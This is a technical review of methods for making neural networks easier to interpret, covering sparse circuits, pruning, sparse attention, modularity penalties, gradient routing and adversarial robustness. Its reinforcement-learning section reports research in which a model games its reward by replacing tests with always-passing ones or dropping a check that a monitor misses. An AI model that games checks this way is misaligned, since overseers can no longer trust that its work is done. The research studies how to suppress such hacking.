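Before a transformer turns its residual stream into predictions, a normalisation layer divides the residual stream vector by its overall size. Suppose that ten nodes in the full model each write 1 unit in the direction that favours the correct token, and that everything else adds up to 30 units in perpendicular directions. The vector has length √(10² + 30²) = 31.6, so after division by the length, the strength in that direction is 10/31.6, or 0.32. If the search for a sparse circuit keeps only one of the ten nodes and cuts the perpendicular part to 3 units, the length falls to √(1² + 3²) = 3.16. The strength is again 0.32, so one node appears to have the same effect as all ten had in the full model.

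Drori found that the vector entering the last normalisation layer was indeed smaller in pruned models. He then made the pruned model divide by the full model's values, which in the example would reduce the single node's strength to 0.03. With this change, the circuits needed for a given loss became much larger. In his larger model, circuits found this way did better on same-gender prompts, but in a smaller model they did worse. Drori found this surprising and warned that he might have chosen lucky search settings for one model and unlucky ones for the other.

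Drori concludes that the search method is flawed, and that his results have little bearing on whether sparse training is promising. But the flaw casts doubt on the 16-fold difference in circuit size, because that figure comes from running the same kind of search on sparse and dense models. He suggests finding a good measure of faithfulness, changing the search to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits.

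### Ablating at random and against an adversary

Removing everything outside a circuit at once is a lenient test of whether the circuit describes the real computation, because the effects of the removed parts can cancel out. Suppose node A raises the right token's score by 3 and node B lowers it by 3. Deleting both leaves the score unchanged, so the search can discard them, even though deleting either alone would change the output. A large model has so many possible combinations of deletions that a search may find one whose side effects happen to add up to the right answer.

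In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) set a stricter condition. Removing the parts outside an explanation, wholly or partly and in any combination, must not change the model's output. With n parts there are 2ⁿ combinations even without partial removals, so they test a sample. They choose some removals at random and others adversarially, using gradient ascent to find those that change the output most.

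The nonsense circuit would fail this test, because one permitted combination is to remove nothing, and the full model does not continue a story with "when" after every female name. But an unrestricted adversary could also break a correct explanation by combining many tiny effects on one input. When Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate their method, they require the adversary to make the same choices for a whole batch of texts, and they do not think an explanation should have to survive every possible attack.

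### Testing one weight at a time

Deleting a single weight and leaving the rest of the model intact is another way to avoid a misleading search. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim do this on text similar to each model's training data, without choosing a task beforehand. As described earlier, a language model writes a short rule for when the weight matters, and the rule must pass two checks.

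Suppose that deleting a weight raises the loss from 2.00 to 2.10 (real effects are far smaller). Restoring the weight only where the rule holds lowers the loss to 2.02, which recovers 80% of the effect. Restoring it only where the rule does not hold lowers the loss to 2.09, which recovers 10%. The rule passes because the first figure is above the 75% limit and the second is below the 25% limit.

The measured share of interpretable weights depends heavily on how strictly the researchers test the rules on new text:

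| Model | Same text | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

In the last column, a weight counts only if its average score over ten samples is reliably high enough. An earlier abstract of the study, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which matches the column for one new sample. Sparse models' advantage grows under the stricter test because their scores are more stable. Lasting differences between weights accounted for 85–90% of the variation in scores in the sparse models, compared with 47% in Pythia-70m. Most of the remaining variation in Pythia-70m depended on which text the researchers used.

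Individual weights can also show detail that a neuron's activation doesn't. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights, and different weights matter for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. In Drori's sparse model, one neuron appears to detect speech verbs such as "whispered". Some of its inputs raise its activation on those verbs, and others lower it on mental verbs such as "thought".

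The absolute percentages are less reliable than the ranking of the models. Replacing the language model that writes the rules changed the percentages by up to about 30 points but left the ranking the same. The rules mostly test one or two nearby words, so a weight with a subtler role may fail even if a person could explain it. For one weight in the string-closing circuit, the best rule based only on the current token scored −0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Letting the rule use up to eight previous tokens raised the score to 0.83.

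This is better evidence for sparse training than circuit size is, because the method does not search for a combination of nodes that solves a chosen task. But a rule describes when a weight matters, not what the model computes with it, so even good rules for many weights would not explain how the model closes a string.

### Pruning a trained vision model

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) tests whether deleting a trained model's least important weights makes it easier to understand. The model is DeiT-III, a transformer that classifies images. Pruning here means deleting weights permanently, not searching for a circuit. Zhang pruned 70% or 90% of the weights, then trained the model further to recover its accuracy. Zhang also gave an unpruned copy the same further training, to account for changes caused by the training alone.

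For each of 100 image classes, Zhang searched for the smallest set of nodes that reproduces the model's own decisions about that class, right or wrong. To account for Drori's findings, Zhang requires the normalisation layers to divide by at least the full model's value and compares only circuits that agree with their models equally well. Without the restriction on normalisation, the dense model's circuits lost much more accuracy than those of the most heavily pruned models, which would have made pruning look better than it was.

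Pruned circuits contained about three times fewer weights at 70% sparsity and nine times fewer at 90%, but only because the whole model had fewer weights. Measured in nodes, they were slightly larger than the dense circuits:

| Measure | Dense | Dense, trained further | 70% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit size, share of nodes | 15.0% | – | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Circuit's share of remaining weights | 22.8% | – | 24.2% | 24.9% |
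| Neuron selectivity (0.5 is chance) | 0.853 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.774 |
| SAE feature selectivity | 0.687 | 0.673 | 0.661 | – |
| Advantage of attribution map over random | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

Selectivity is how well a neuron or feature separates one class from the others. For neurons, further training alone caused most of the decline in selectivity. An attribution map ranks pixels by their importance to a prediction, and the last row compares deleting pixels in that order with deleting them at random. Heavily pruned models lost confidence almost as fast under random deletion, so the maps had little advantage over random order.

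Zhang also tested whether each class's circuit contained what the model needs to predict that class. The model in this test had 70% of its weights deleted and was not retrained afterward. Restoring the deleted weights inside a class's own circuit undid 93% of the damage to that class's predictions, measured in log-probability. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or from random nodes undid at most 42%. For the American alligator class, accuracy had fallen from 92% to 48%, and restoring its circuit brought accuracy back to 92%. This makes it less likely that pruning had simplified the model's decisions in a way that the circuits missed.

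The result does not contradict Gao and colleagues, whose model has sparse connections while it learns and can regain deleted weights. Zhang deletes weights from a dense model that has already been trained. Zhang hypothesises that training can organise a computation around sparsity but later deletion cannot. Testing this would require training the same vision model with sparse weights from scratch. Zhang also leaves at least 10% of the weights, whereas Gao and colleagues' sparsest models keep about 0.1%.

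### Circuits from ordinary neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) disputes an assumption behind sparse training, that ordinary neurons make poor units for circuits. It argues that earlier comparisons used the wrong values from the feed-forward layer. The layer computes its neurons' activations and then multiplies them by an output matrix. Researchers had usually compared SAE features with the product, whose coordinates have no special role. Arora and colleagues instead use the activations themselves, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. In Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary language model, this change made circuits about 100 times smaller.

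They tested subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "does" instead of "do" after "The athlete that the managers like". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the answer, kept the highest-ranked ones and set the others to their average activations. With a better way to estimate these effects, about 200 neurons were enough to preserve almost all of the model's preference for the right verb, and circuits made of SAE features were no longer smaller than circuits made of neurons.

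The neurons can also show intermediate steps. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Arora and colleagues traced 257 neurons for this question and selected 23 whose descriptions fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. Changing the activations of five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state.

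Arora and colleagues' tests show whether a circuit is sufficient, but not whether the pruned model works like the full one, so Drori's objection applies here too. It may apply with less force, because ranking neurons by estimated effect gives a method less freedom than optimising a mask for task loss. For this reason, Drori expected attribution graphs, which researchers build in a similar way, to be more faithful, but he had not tested this.

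A circuit with few neurons can still have many connections. When Arora and colleagues also pruned connections, they needed roughly 100,000 of them to keep just over 80% of the performance, whereas Gao and colleagues' string-closing circuit has nine. The models and tasks are too different for a direct comparison. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that their more complete circuits still have too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

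The neurons in a circuit can also vary from one example of a task to the next. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task, across six tasks and five models. Each circuit contained the top 10% of neurons, making it much larger than Arora and colleagues' circuits. In the median case, neurons that appeared in the circuits for at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of an example's circuit.

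These few shared neurons mattered for most of the tasks, and removing them hurt their own task more than others. Whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks were much more consistent, with a median of 89% under one ranking method, but removing another task's circuit did almost as much harm as removing the task's own. Two ranking methods also found different neuron circuits for the same task, with only 16% of their combined neurons in common. The results for ordinary neurons therefore weaken the claim that interpretable circuits require special training, but the evidence for a stable circuit is strongest on tasks with very uniform sentences.

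### Taking dense weights apart after training

Bushnaq and colleagues keep the trained model and look for better units inside its weights. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads one direction in the activations and writes one direction. They train the pieces to add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed for any input, and apply the random and adversarial removals described above during training. A piece of an attention layer can span several heads, so the method can describe a computation that no single head carries out.

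They decomposed 24 matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 pieces remained in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each position in a text. With all the pieces, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.72. Under random removals it was 2.84, which matched the original model's loss after 27% of its pretraining compute. When they kept only the pieces marked as needed, the loss matched the original model's after about 8–12% of that compute, depending on the cut-off.

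The adversarial test shows that the explanations are still incomplete. After the adversary had optimised for 20 steps, the divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83, and much of the generated text still made some sense. After 160 steps, the divergence was 25, and Bushnaq and colleagues say that the decomposition is not robust at that point.

It is also unclear whether the method works on larger models. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports that in larger models the pieces are uninterpretable and poor targets for editing. Yan and colleagues, who also propose a competing method, replaced a single matrix in GPT-2 Small and could not get the original version of Bushnaq and colleagues' method accurate enough to compare circuits fairly.

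Experiments by Yan and colleagues help separate the value of sparse connections from the value of sparse training. They split a GPT-2 matrix into two sparse factors and, for comparison, used two other methods to split the same matrix into dense factors. The dense factors reproduced the matrix exactly, but their circuits needed more connections to perform equally well. The smaller circuits therefore depended on the sparse connections, which Yan and colleagues added after training, and not just on having new units. However, their circuit tests set everything outside the circuit to its average at once, so they do not rule out the kind of cancellation that random and adversarial removals are designed to expose.

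## Sparse attention, separate modules and routed gradients

Sparse weights limit which neurons can influence each other. Researchers have also tried to simplify information flow while leaving most weights nonzero, by restricting which tokens exchange information, which groups of neurons connect, or which training examples can change which neurons.

### Sparse attention after pretraining

An attention edge is a route along which one attention head passes information from one token position to another. In an ordinary transformer, every edge carries some information because the softmax function that sets the attention proportions never returns exactly zero. For a 512-token text, each head has 131,328 possible edges, including each token's edge to itself.

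In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026) train a pretrained model further until it uses very few of these edges. They give every edge a gate that opens with probability σ(q·k), where q is the query at the reading position, k is the key at the position it reads from, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The model samples each gate as 0 or 1 and multiplies the attention proportion by it. If a token attends to three positions with proportions 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and only the first gate is open, the head outputs 0.7 times the first position's value.

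Adding up the gate probabilities gives the expected number of open edges, which gradient descent can reduce. An ordinary penalty on this number would need a strength chosen by hand. Draye and colleagues instead choose a limit τ for the next-token prediction loss and minimise the expected number of edges, subject to loss ≤ τ. In practice the training program minimises

edges + λ × (loss − τ)

and keeps adjusting λ. When the loss is above τ, λ rises and prediction counts for more. When the loss is below τ, λ falls and the model closes more edges. The loss therefore stays close to the limit while the number of edges keeps falling. An extra term in the objective keeps the model's predictions close to those of the original.

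| Model | Text length in tokens | Original loss | Limit τ | Final loss | Edges in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 64 | 3.48 | 3.50 | 3.501 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B (7 billion parameters) | 512 | 2.24 | 2.29 | 2.287 | 0.44% |

In GPT-2, this leaves an average of fewer than ten edges per head for a whole 64-token text. Both loss limits are slightly above the original loss, although the abstract describes the pretraining loss as retained. For OLMo, the difference is equivalent to giving the correct next token about 5% less probability, as a geometric mean. OLMo's scores on standard benchmarks stayed close to the original model's.

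To measure circuit size, Draye and colleagues run the model on pairs of prompts that call for different answers. They rank each head or edge by how much the answer shifts when they replace its activation with the one from the other prompt. They then keep the highest-ranked components, freeze the rest, and count how many they need to preserve 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. When GPT-2 repeated a string of letters, the original model needed 61 heads and the sparse one 9. Across the tasks and both models, the sparse circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges.

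These figures come from ranking the components separately for each prompt. Most of the advantage remained with a single ranking for each task, but the sparse GPT-2 needed more heads than the original on one task, which was to complete a range of years with a later year than the first. Draye and colleagues suspect that the sparse model uses different circuits for different examples of this task.

Sparse attention also makes it easier to trace how one feature influences another. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse GPT-2 carried 80% of the influence of the features for "large" on the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original. Skipping closed edges, which contribute exactly nothing, cut the time needed to analyse one prompt from several hours to several minutes.

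A closed gate is better evidence of simplicity than a node removed by a circuit search, because the full model does not use the gated edge either. The remaining edges still need a search, which allows the same cancelling effects as the search for weight-sparse circuits. Each open edge also carries a whole vector, which may contain many features, and the feed-forward layers keep all their connections. The method therefore simplifies where information goes more than what the model does with it.

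Training each model took about 14 days, on one H100 for GPT-2 and eight for OLMo. Draye and colleagues leave open how well the method works on tasks that need dense or long-range attention, which is hard to test with only 64 or 512 tokens. They also do not know whether sparse attention throughout pretraining would give simpler circuits, but a toy model they trained this way is encouraging. It adds two-digit numbers. In its first layer, each digit of the answer attends to the digits that it has to add, and the second layer attends to the carry only when there is one.

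### Penalties for separate modules

If a network consisted of modules with few connections between them, a researcher could study one module at a time. Ordinary training does little to encourage this structure. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) point out in *Seeing is Believing* that the loss and the usual penalties stay the same when neurons in a layer swap places, so they cannot favour connections between neighbours. Liu and colleagues give every neuron a position in space and penalise each connection in proportion to its length. On simple tasks, this produced networks with visible modules. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extends the same kind of penalty to reward-based training.

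Another approach is to penalise connections between clusters chosen in advance. Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024), in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*, called their version the enmeshment loss. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, use a corrected formula. They divide the inputs and outputs of a weight matrix W into the same number of clusters and calculate

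C = (sum of Wᵢⱼ² where i and j are in the same cluster) / (sum of all Wᵢⱼ²).

Training then minimises the ordinary loss minus λC. Since 1 − C is the share of squared weight between clusters, this is equivalent to penalising that share. The 2024 formula used unsquared weights, so positive and negative weights could cancel. It also added the term to the loss instead of subtracting it, which taken literally would reward connections between clusters.

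If the copying network has input a and hidden unit 1 in one cluster, and input b and hidden unit 2 in the other, the identity version has C = 1. In the version rotated by 45 degrees, all four weights in the first matrix have a square of 0.5 and two of them connect different clusters, so C = 0.5. This penalty and weight decay both use squared weights, but only this penalty selects the readable version, because the clusters tie each hidden unit to a particular input. If every cluster had two inputs and two hidden units, the network could still rotate the units within a cluster without changing C.

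Without the penalty, networks are far from modular. When a clustering algorithm divided a layer of an image classifier in two, C was 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a random division. Golechha and colleagues arbitrarily chose four equal blocks of neighbouring neurons, and two rounds of fine-tuning with the penalty raised C in Pythia-70m from 0.24 to 0.97.

The clearest benefit was smaller circuits in a 271,424-parameter classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. On average, circuits in the ordinary network had 61% more parameters than those in the modular one. The penalty acted on only a small fraction of the network's weights, so removing those weights cannot by itself explain the difference. Results on handwritten digits were similar. The search that removes connections one at a time required too much computation for larger models, so there is no such measurement for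 a language model.

The 2024 paper also claimed that the modules specialised in different classes. Golechha and colleagues withdrew the paper in July 2025, noting that some of their interpretations were incorrect and that the techniques did not scale well. The corrected study compares the modules with arbitrary blocks of neurons in an ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, the modules did specialise (one was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks), but so did blocks in the ordinary network. In a one-billion-parameter Gemma model fine-tuned on chemistry questions, neither the modules nor the arbitrary blocks specialised by topic, and the modular model performed worse. In GPT-2, for 80% of the samples, no single module could make the right prediction on its own.

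A small transformer that learned modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) split completely into separate modules and still solved the task. It appeared to use the same algorithm as an ordinary transformer, which suggests that the penalty had divided up the computation without changing it. Golechha and colleagues conclude that their modules do not bring the expected interpretability benefits, and suggest that they may have divided the networks at the wrong level of detail. The penalty limits how much the clusters interact but does not specify what each should learn, so a concept can still be spread over several clusters if each receives the inputs it needs.

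### Sparse activations and experts

An older idea is to limit how many neurons respond at once. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic replaced the usual nonlinear function in a transformer's feed-forward layers with softmax linear units, which multiply each neuron's input by its softmax proportion among all the neurons in the layer:

output of neuron i = xᵢ × softmax(x)ᵢ.

In a layer of four neurons, the inputs 3, 0, 0 and 0 become 2.61, 0, 0 and 0. If the signal is spread evenly, with an input of 1.5 to each neuron, each output is 0.375. The two input vectors have the same length, but the first output vector is about three and a half times as long as the second. The function therefore discourages a network from representing a concept with many neurons.

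People could interpret a larger share of the neurons in the resulting models. But the new function alone made the models perform worse, so the researchers added a normalisation layer after it to restore performance. That layer scales small activations back up, which means a concept spread thinly over many neurons can still affect the rest of the model. The researchers found evidence that this was happening. Some features had become easier to see, but others had probably become harder to find.

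Mixture-of-experts models apply sparsity to whole blocks of neurons, but the standard version that Mankash and colleagues tested was harder to interpret than a dense model. Other researchers train each expert to have a single meaning. In Monet, a 2024 architecture that Golechha and colleagues discuss, different types of input come to use different experts during training, without anyone assigning the types beforehand. Researchers still have to find out what each expert has learned.

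### Routing gradients by type of data

Gradient routing avoids that step by deciding in advance which neurons will learn from which data. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, leave the loss and the network's outputs unchanged and alter only backpropagation. Let D(v) be the derivative of the loss that the training program uses for some value v inside the network. If v feeds into later values u, then

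D(v) = Σ α × D(u) × ∂u/∂v,

where the sum runs over all the u, and α is a mask that can differ from one example to the next. If every α is 1, this is ordinary backpropagation. Setting an α to 0 stops an example from changing anything through that path.

In a simple example, a network has two inputs, a and b, and two hidden units, each standing for a block of neurons. The output is the sum of the hidden units. Examples of type A have a = 1 and b = 0, examples of type B have a = 0 and b = 1, and the target is always 1. The four input weights start at zero, and the loss is half the squared error.

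On the first type A example, the output is 0 and the error is −1, so the derivative for each of the two weights from a is −1. With a step size of 0.1, ordinary training raises both weights to 0.1 and continues until each reaches 0.5. Under routing, type A examples can change only block 1 and type B examples only block 2, so the weight from a to block 1 has to reach 1 by itself, as does the weight from b to block 2.

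| | Ordinary training | Routed training |
|---|---|---|
| Weights from a to blocks 1 and 2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 0 |
| Weights from b to blocks 1 and 2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 1 |
| Output on types A and B | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Output on types A and B without block 2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 0 |

Both networks solve the task perfectly. Deleting block 2 damages both types in the ordinary network, but in the routed one it removes type B and leaves type A intact.

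Cloud and colleagues did the same with handwritten digits. Their network compresses each image into 32 numbers and then reconstructs it. They routed the digits 0–4 to the first 16 numbers and 5–9 to the other 16, and added an L1 penalty on the numbers. A new decoder given only the second half could reconstruct the digits 5–9, but it produced nearly the same image for all the digits 0–4. Training on different digits does not produce this separation by itself, since a network trained on only one of the two sets learned a code that also worked well for the other.

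Routing can also give a meaning to a single coordinate of the residual stream. A loss on outputs does not tie meanings to particular coordinates, because the model can represent the same information in a rotated basis. In a 303-million-parameter model, Cloud and colleagues let gradients from predicting the word "California" update the middle layers only through the first residual channel. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that channel included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had not routed gradients for any of these. Adding a number to the channel made the model write about California.

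### Removing what a block has learned

Most work on gradient routing aims to remove a capability, such as knowledge of dangerous biology. Filtering the relevant text out of the training data is an alternative, but filters miss some of it. Cloud and colleagues simulated this incomplete filtering with a small model trained on children's stories, aiming to remove knowledge of stories about forests and trees. They added neurons, routed the labelled forest stories to them, and deleted the neurons after training. When some forest stories had no label, this method removed more of the knowledge than filtering out the labelled stories did.

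Cloud and colleagues attribute this to what they call absorption. Training on the labelled stories creates useful features in the added neurons. These neurons are also active on unlabelled forest stories, where they reduce the error, so the rest of the network gets a weaker training signal to learn the same features. For comparison, they tested a model with two separate experts, one for labelled forest stories and one for everything else. The unlabelled forest stories went only to the second expert, which learned about forests from them, so deleting the forest expert did not remove this knowledge.

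Removal also damages other abilities. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, the researchers routed 20 words related to virology to a block of neurons. Deleting the block raised the loss by 1.69 on biology text and by 1.94 on general text. The effect became selective only after they trained the model briefly on general text and then on two biology examples, to see how easily the knowledge came back. The loss on biology text was then still 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 for general text.

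The original masks stop the derivative that flows back through a block's activations, but not the derivative for the weights that read from those activations. Suppose the output weights in the example above could also learn, and block 2 has an activation of 0.2 on a type A example with an error of −1. The gradient for block 2's output weight is then 0.2 × (−1) = −0.2, so the type A example still changes a weight meant for type B.

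*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) closes this gap by masking weight gradients. Text with the target label updates only the target block. For text that is clearly about something else, the model runs with the block switched off, so it learns to work without it. Text with an uncertain label can update all the weights. The researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, with biology as the knowledge to remove. At any given loss on other topics, the routed model performed worse on biology than models trained on filtered data. It needed about 6% more compute to reach the same general ability.

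The biology was also hard to restore. The routed model needed to train on 92 million tokens of biology to match an ordinary model. A model trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental science needed the same amount, while a model that had unlearned biology after training needed only 13 million. In tests on smaller models, less information leaked from unlabelled text into the rest of the network as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. Shilov and colleagues take this as a sign that routing may work better in larger models, although even the largest model in these tests was very small.

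*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts the idea to a mixture of experts. Training on hazardous text updates only designated experts, training on general text updates only the original ones, and both update the routers. The designated experts are unavailable on general text, so the model has to perform well without them.

### Routing in reward-based training

Routing is also possible in reward-based training, because the policy gradient is a sum over sampled outputs and the program can mask each output's contribution separately. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) use routing against reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the reward was meant to measure. They assume a monitor that catches only some of the hacks.

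The method freezes a pretrained model and adds two small sets of neurons to every feed-forward layer. Both sets are active while the model writes its answers. If the monitor flags an answer, training updates only the "forget" set, with double the usual gradient. Otherwise, it updates both sets. The model also trains on a separate task that offers no opportunity to hack, with only the "retain" set active, so that it learns to work without the forget set, which the researchers delete after training.

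In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B had to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It returned its solution with a test program and received the full reward if the solution passed. The model could therefore cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, which the monitor detected, or by removing the check that each number appears only once, which the monitor missed. With a penalty for flagged answers, the model never used the first trick but used the second on about 26% of problems. With routing, it replaced the test on up to 38% of problems during training but almost never hacked after the deletion. On a version of the task that could not be hacked, it solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training.

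The monitor's output affects which neurons learn from an answer, but not how much reward the answer earns. Hacks that the monitor misses therefore earn no more reward than those it catches, so the model has no incentive to switch to them. A control run supports this explanation. When both sets of neurons learned from every answer, deleting the forget set still left hacks on about 22% of problems. However, in a variant where only half the problems allowed hacks, adding a prompt during training and removing it afterwards worked as well as routing.

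Ward and colleagues also applied the method to supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3-32B on records of coding work that included hacks. The resulting model never hacked, even when prompts encouraged it, and it solved as many tasks as a model trained on perfectly filtered records. The researchers also tested a model of 135 million parameters in six small environments. Here they did use the monitor in the reward, but only for practice with the forget set switched off, and the method suppressed hacks that the monitor could not detect.

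### Prior knowledge, cost and scale

Of the three approaches, routing requires the most preparation, because someone has to decide which capability matters and label at least part of the data. Cloud and colleagues also found that the results were sensitive to the choice of data, network region and mask strength.

| | Sparse attention | Module penalty | Gradient routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed beforehand | A pretrained model and a limit on the loss | The number and boundaries of the clusters | A block for each data type and labels for some of the data |
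| Cost in capability | Loss higher by 0.02 to 0.05 | Little on CIFAR-10, worse performance in Gemma | About 6% more compute in the Wikipedia test, higher loss on retained text in several others |
| Largest model | 7 billion parameters | 1 billion | 8 billion in reward-based training, 32 billion in supervised fine-tuning |

The largest figures for routing come from neurons added to a frozen model, whose own computations remain as hard to read as before. Cloud et al. and Shilov et al. routed gradients through whole models, but those models had fewer than a billion parameters. A researcher who uses routing knows which block to delete or watch, but would need a circuit to know how the neurons in it produce the behaviour. Knowing the block may be enough to remove a known capability, and it avoids having to explain the rest of the network. Routing offers little help with a capability that nobody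 thought to label. Methods that interpret an update's features and use them to select what it teaches try to reduce this dependence on labels. Sparse attention doesn't need labels and can expose a route through the model that nobody was looking for, but a researcher still has to interpret the information that passes along it.

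## What training for robustness does to internal features

Adversarial training changes the inputs that a network trains on, whereas the methods described so far change its connections or control which neurons learn from which data. Researchers developed adversarial training to make networks harder to fool, and later noticed that the trained networks also seemed easier to interpret.

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a network misclassifies it, although a person would still classify it correctly. In an image, the change can be too small to see.

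### Training on the worst small change

Adversarial training looks for such alterations during training and updates the weights on the altered inputs. Its objective is

min over θ of E[ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), t) ],

where δ is the change to the input and ε limits its size. The inner part finds the change that raises the loss most, and the outer part adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed input.

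For a large network, finding the worst change exactly is impractical, so training programs usually approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). At each step, the program uses backpropagation to calculate how the loss depends on the input instead of the weights. It then moves the input slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and if the total change exceeds ε, it shrinks the change back to the limit. After several steps, it updates the weights. A ten-step attack therefore adds ten forward and backward passes to every update.

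A penalty can approximate the same objective. When ε is very small, the loss is nearly a straight line around x, and the worst change raises it by about ε|∇ₓL|, where ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Making this gradient small should therefore make the network harder to fool. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, minimised

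L + λ|∇ₓL|²,

a formula that goes back to work on "double backpropagation" in 1992. The name reflects the need to differentiate an expression that already contains a derivative.

One study trained small image networks on two sets of digits and one of letters. It used the penalty strength that made the networks most resistant to attacks while keeping at least 97% of normal accuracy. These networks resisted adversarial examples made for other networks, but seemed vulnerable when the attacker knew their weights. The images that fooled them also looked different from those that fooled other networks. When an attack made one of them misread a 0 as another digit, the altered image often resembled that digit to a person too. In a pilot study, 11 people rated such mistakes as more legitimate than those of other networks.

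### Accuracy and faint patterns

Robustness can reduce accuracy even with unlimited data. Suppose a label is +1 or −1, and one input number matches it 90% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. A hundred other numbers each equal 0.2 times the label plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each of these predicts the label poorly on its own, but the sign of their average matches the label 97.7% of the time.

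An attacker who can shift every number by up to 0.4 can move the average of the faint numbers from around 0.2 times the label to around −0.2 times the label, which reduces its accuracy to 2.3%. The same attack can shrink the first number's magnitude from 1 to 0.6 but can't change its sign, so a classifier that uses only that number is right 90% of the time with or without the attack. Adversarial training favours this classifier, while ordinary training favours one that also uses the faint numbers.

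Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that robustness and accuracy conflict in a simple setting. In a variation of their example, *Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision* (2020) calculates that the best possible classifier on unaltered inputs is 94.4% accurate, while a robust one is 88.0% accurate. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compares 18 ordinary image classifiers and finds a related pattern, in which the more accurate ones tend to be easier to fool. On one of its fitted curves, the change needed to fool a model is about two-thirds smaller at 80% accuracy than at 60%.

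Tsipras and colleagues also reported that the features of robust networks match human perception better. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, found that one can approximately reconstruct an image from a robust network's activations, and can visualise and manipulate its features directly. The numerical example suggests why a robust network's input gradients might also look more meaningful. The ordinary classifier's gradient is spread over a hundred faint inputs, while the robust classifier's falls on a single strong input.

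Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that real classifiers use many such faint patterns, which predict the label but are invisible to people. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) recounts an experiment behind this idea. Ilyas and colleagues altered images so that a network put them in a wrong class, then labelled them with that class. The labels looked like mistakes to a person, but a new network trained on these images classified ordinary images correctly. The invisible alterations must therefore have carried information useful for classifying real images.

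### How shared directions create weak points

This account describes patterns in the data but does not explain how a network represents them. Superposition could explain why small changes to an input have large effects, because an attacker can activate many interfering features at once, which ordinary inputs rarely do.

Consider a network that has to choose which of four classes has the most evidence, using only two hidden units. It can store A and C as opposite directions of one unit, and B and D as opposite directions of the other. The score for A is then the evidence for A minus the evidence for C, and the score for B is the evidence for B minus the evidence for D. An attacker changes each input by 0.06:

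| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence before | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Evidence after | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Network's score before | 0.90 | 0.70 | −0.90 | −0.70 |
| Network's score after | 0.78 | 0.82 | −0.78 | −0.82 |

The network now chooses B, even though A still has the most evidence. Half of the shift came from the inputs for C and D, which should not affect the choice between A and B. With four hidden units, each score could equal the evidence for its class, and the same attack would fail.

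Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied networks of this kind with up to 90 classes. They calculated the most effective attack from the weights and compared it with the attacks PGD found. The cosine similarity was between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means identical directions. When a network had one hidden unit per class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

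The same geometry helps explain why an attack on one network often works on another. When the inputs were uncorrelated, networks with different random starting weights arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations made all the networks arrange the classes in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred.

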